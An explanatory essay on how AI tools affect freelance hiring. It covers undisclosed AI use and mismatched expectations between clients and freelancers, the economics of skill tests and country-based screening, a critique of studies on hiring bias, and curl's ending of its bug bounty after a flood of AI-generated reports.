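When clients don't say whether AI is allowed, freelancers guess. They treat low pay, large volumes and short deadlines as permission to use it. One said that a client who wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday was giving "a clear green light for AI". Another assumed that clients could recognize AI work and took their silence as "a silent 'yes'", but some clients may say nothing because they cannot recognize it.

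The two sides also differ on disclosure afterwards. About 26 percent of clients thought freelancers should volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9 percent of freelancers said they would. If clients and freelancers were paired at random, nearly a quarter of pairs would match a client who expects to be told with a freelancer who would not volunteer it. In Hwang and colleagues' sample, 79 percent of freelancers used AI, so a misunderstanding could arise in roughly one pair in five, though most would go unnoticed. When a client does find out, the freelancer may believe the client had agreed to the use of AI, while the client feels deceived. The freelancers thought clients might then end the contract or demand a refund, although none reported such a conflict.

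Written AI policies leave room for misunderstanding. The researchers showed clients' policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what each one allowed. Freelancers agreed most about explicit bans, but still thought these allowed somewhat more than the clients intended. Some clients who wrote "no AI" allowed it for administrative tasks or drafting. Policies that allowed AI only for "minor" tasks caused more confusion. Freelancers considered drafting an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. Clients also wanted freelancers who broke a ban to admit it, but freelancers often saw a ban as a reason to keep quiet.

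Hwang and colleagues recommend listing the specific uses of AI that are permitted and forbidden. The Texas shop owner could write that the translator may use AI for a first draft, that a fluent Spanish speaker must revise every description, and that the translator must name the tool. This would take two minutes, and because Upwork allows AI by default, it would give the owner specific terms to cite in a dispute.

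### Testing candidates

Buyers can also give applicants a short exercise. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants can do a job well. If all 30 pass the exercise, along with 14 of the other 70, then 68 percent of the 44 remaining candidates are good. If AI lets 56 of the 70 weak applicants pass, 86 candidates remain and only 35 percent are good, hardly better than the 30 percent expected from choosing at random.

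A test therefore needs to measure something AI cannot do for the applicant. A live conversation about the applicant's earlier work is harder to fake than a written exercise, but Anthropic found North Korean workers who had passed technical interviews with AI's help. For jobs where AI use is acceptable, a buyer could let applicants use it and judge the result, because someone who can get good work out of AI is then a good candidate.

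Tests also cost too much for small jobs. Paying five applicants $20 each to take a test adds 50 percent to the cost of a $200 job but only 2 percent to the cost of a $5,000 project. If the test is unpaid, the four applicants who aren't hired work for nothing.

### Going back to the same freelancers

Buyers can avoid most of this by hiring someone whose work they already know. A regular client also gives a freelancer a reason not to hide AI use, even if the freelancer's account is new and worth little. In the earlier example, a newcomer with an outside wage of $4 who could do a $200 job by hand gained only $7 on average by hiding AI use, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If getting caught would also lose the newcomer another such job, worth $160 after the cost of their time, the expected loss rises by $16 and handwork becomes the better choice.

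Fiverr's figures fit a market that depends more on established buyers. Its active buyers fell from 4.3 million in late 2022 to 3.1 million in December 2025, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Over nearly the same period, annual spending per buyer rose from about $242 to $342. Multiplying the two gives total spending of about $1.04 billion at the start and $1.06 billion at the end, so higher average spending made up for the lost buyers. The figures don't show whether the remaining buyers spent more or the average rose because small buyers left, or whether buyers returned to the same freelancers.

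If buyers do return to freelancers they know, newcomers lose chances at work, because a buyer may send the next job to a regular freelancer without posting it.

### Screening by country

Some buyers exclude applicants by country. This can seem rational to a buyer who has dozens of proposals to review in little time and believes that people from certain countries are more likely to do poor work or hide AI use. Filtering by country takes seconds instead of the hours needed to check each applicant. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging a person by their group's average because information about the person is hard to get.

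Even if the buyer's belief were correct, the filter would often be a bad bargain. Suppose that 10 percent of hires from country A go wrong and 15 percent from country B, and that a freelancer from A charges $200 while an equally qualified one from B charges $100. If a bad hire costs the buyer H dollars on top of the fee, the two choices cost the same on average when

200 + 0.10H = 100 + 0.15H

which gives H = $2,000. Unless a failure does at least $2,000 of damage, the buyer saves money by hiring from B. The filter also turns away 85 good freelancers for every 15 bad ones. These rates are invented, and no study has shown that hidden AI use is more common among freelancers from low-wage countries.

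The gap also shrinks once a buyer knows something about the individual. If good freelancers pass a work sample nine times in ten and bad ones three times in ten, a candidate from A who passes has a 96 percent chance of being good and one from B has a 94 percent chance, which is less than half the original difference.

Buyers may accept only American freelancers because of working hours, contract law or concern about sanctions. But North Korean workers get past this filter by using stolen American identities, while it excludes honest freelancers in places such as Dhaka.

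Zheng and Shan (2025), in *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, tested whether people prefer American freelancers to equally qualified Indian ones. They used a language model to create pairs of profiles with the same rating, completion rate, hourly rate and tagline, and similar descriptions. Names signalled whether each freelancer was Indian or American. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose whom they would hire. They preferred the American in 299 of 488 pairs of men (61 percent) and 276 of 499 pairs of women (55 percent). The preference for American men is too large to be chance, and the preference for American women is very probably real.

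The participants were not buyers and had no money at stake. They had to pick one of two nearly identical profiles, so even a slight preference could decide the choice, and that preference might matter little if one freelancer were much cheaper. Names signal ethnicity as well as country, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Still, the result fits the preference for applicants from English-speaking countries that Galdin and Silbert found in real hiring.

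Zheng and Shan also collected 12,799 real profiles from Freelancer.com and found that the odds of having any rating below five stars were 38 percent lower for Americans than for Indians. They interpret this as client bias, but the Indian freelancers had more than twice as many reviews, and each review is another chance to lose a perfect record. If one review in 200 is imperfect for everybody, a freelancer with 114 reviews, about the average for Indian men in the data, has a 44 percent chance of at least one imperfect rating, while one with 50 reviews has a 22 percent chance. That alone would produce a larger gap than the one they found, so the ratings are not evidence of bias, and the experiment is much more convincing.

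A 2017 study by Hannák and colleagues found that workers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr who were perceived as Black received lower ratings than other workers. Ratings influence later hiring, so a biased review can make even unprejudiced buyers less likely to hire a freelancer.

Screening by buyers makes applying for work more expensive for honest freelancers. If half of all buyers silently ignore applicants from a country, freelancers there must send twice as many proposals to get the same number of replies, and on Upwork they pay for each one. Some will respond by hiding where they live.

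### Closing open calls

Some organizations have stopped inviting strangers to submit paid work. The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its leader, Daniel Stenberg, announced that these payments would end on 31 January 2026.

Bad bug reports had overwhelmed the curl team. It received seven in one sixteen-hour period, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none was a security flaw, and checking them took a long time. Anyone can generate a plausible report in minutes and hope for a payment, but the project's experts have to read each one as if it might be serious.

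Stenberg had tried milder measures. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people did little because their accounts had no value to them and they could open new ones the next day.

He ended curl's bug bounty payments to discourage badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The people who wrote them lost their reward too. Someone who finds flaws for a living, perhaps in a country where one payment covers a month's rent, has less reason to look for them in curl.

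Magazine editors face a similar flood of pitches. After his investigation, the editor of The Local stopped looking for newcomers among them. Doing so would save a magazine's editors time, but an unknown writer with a true story would have no way to reach them.
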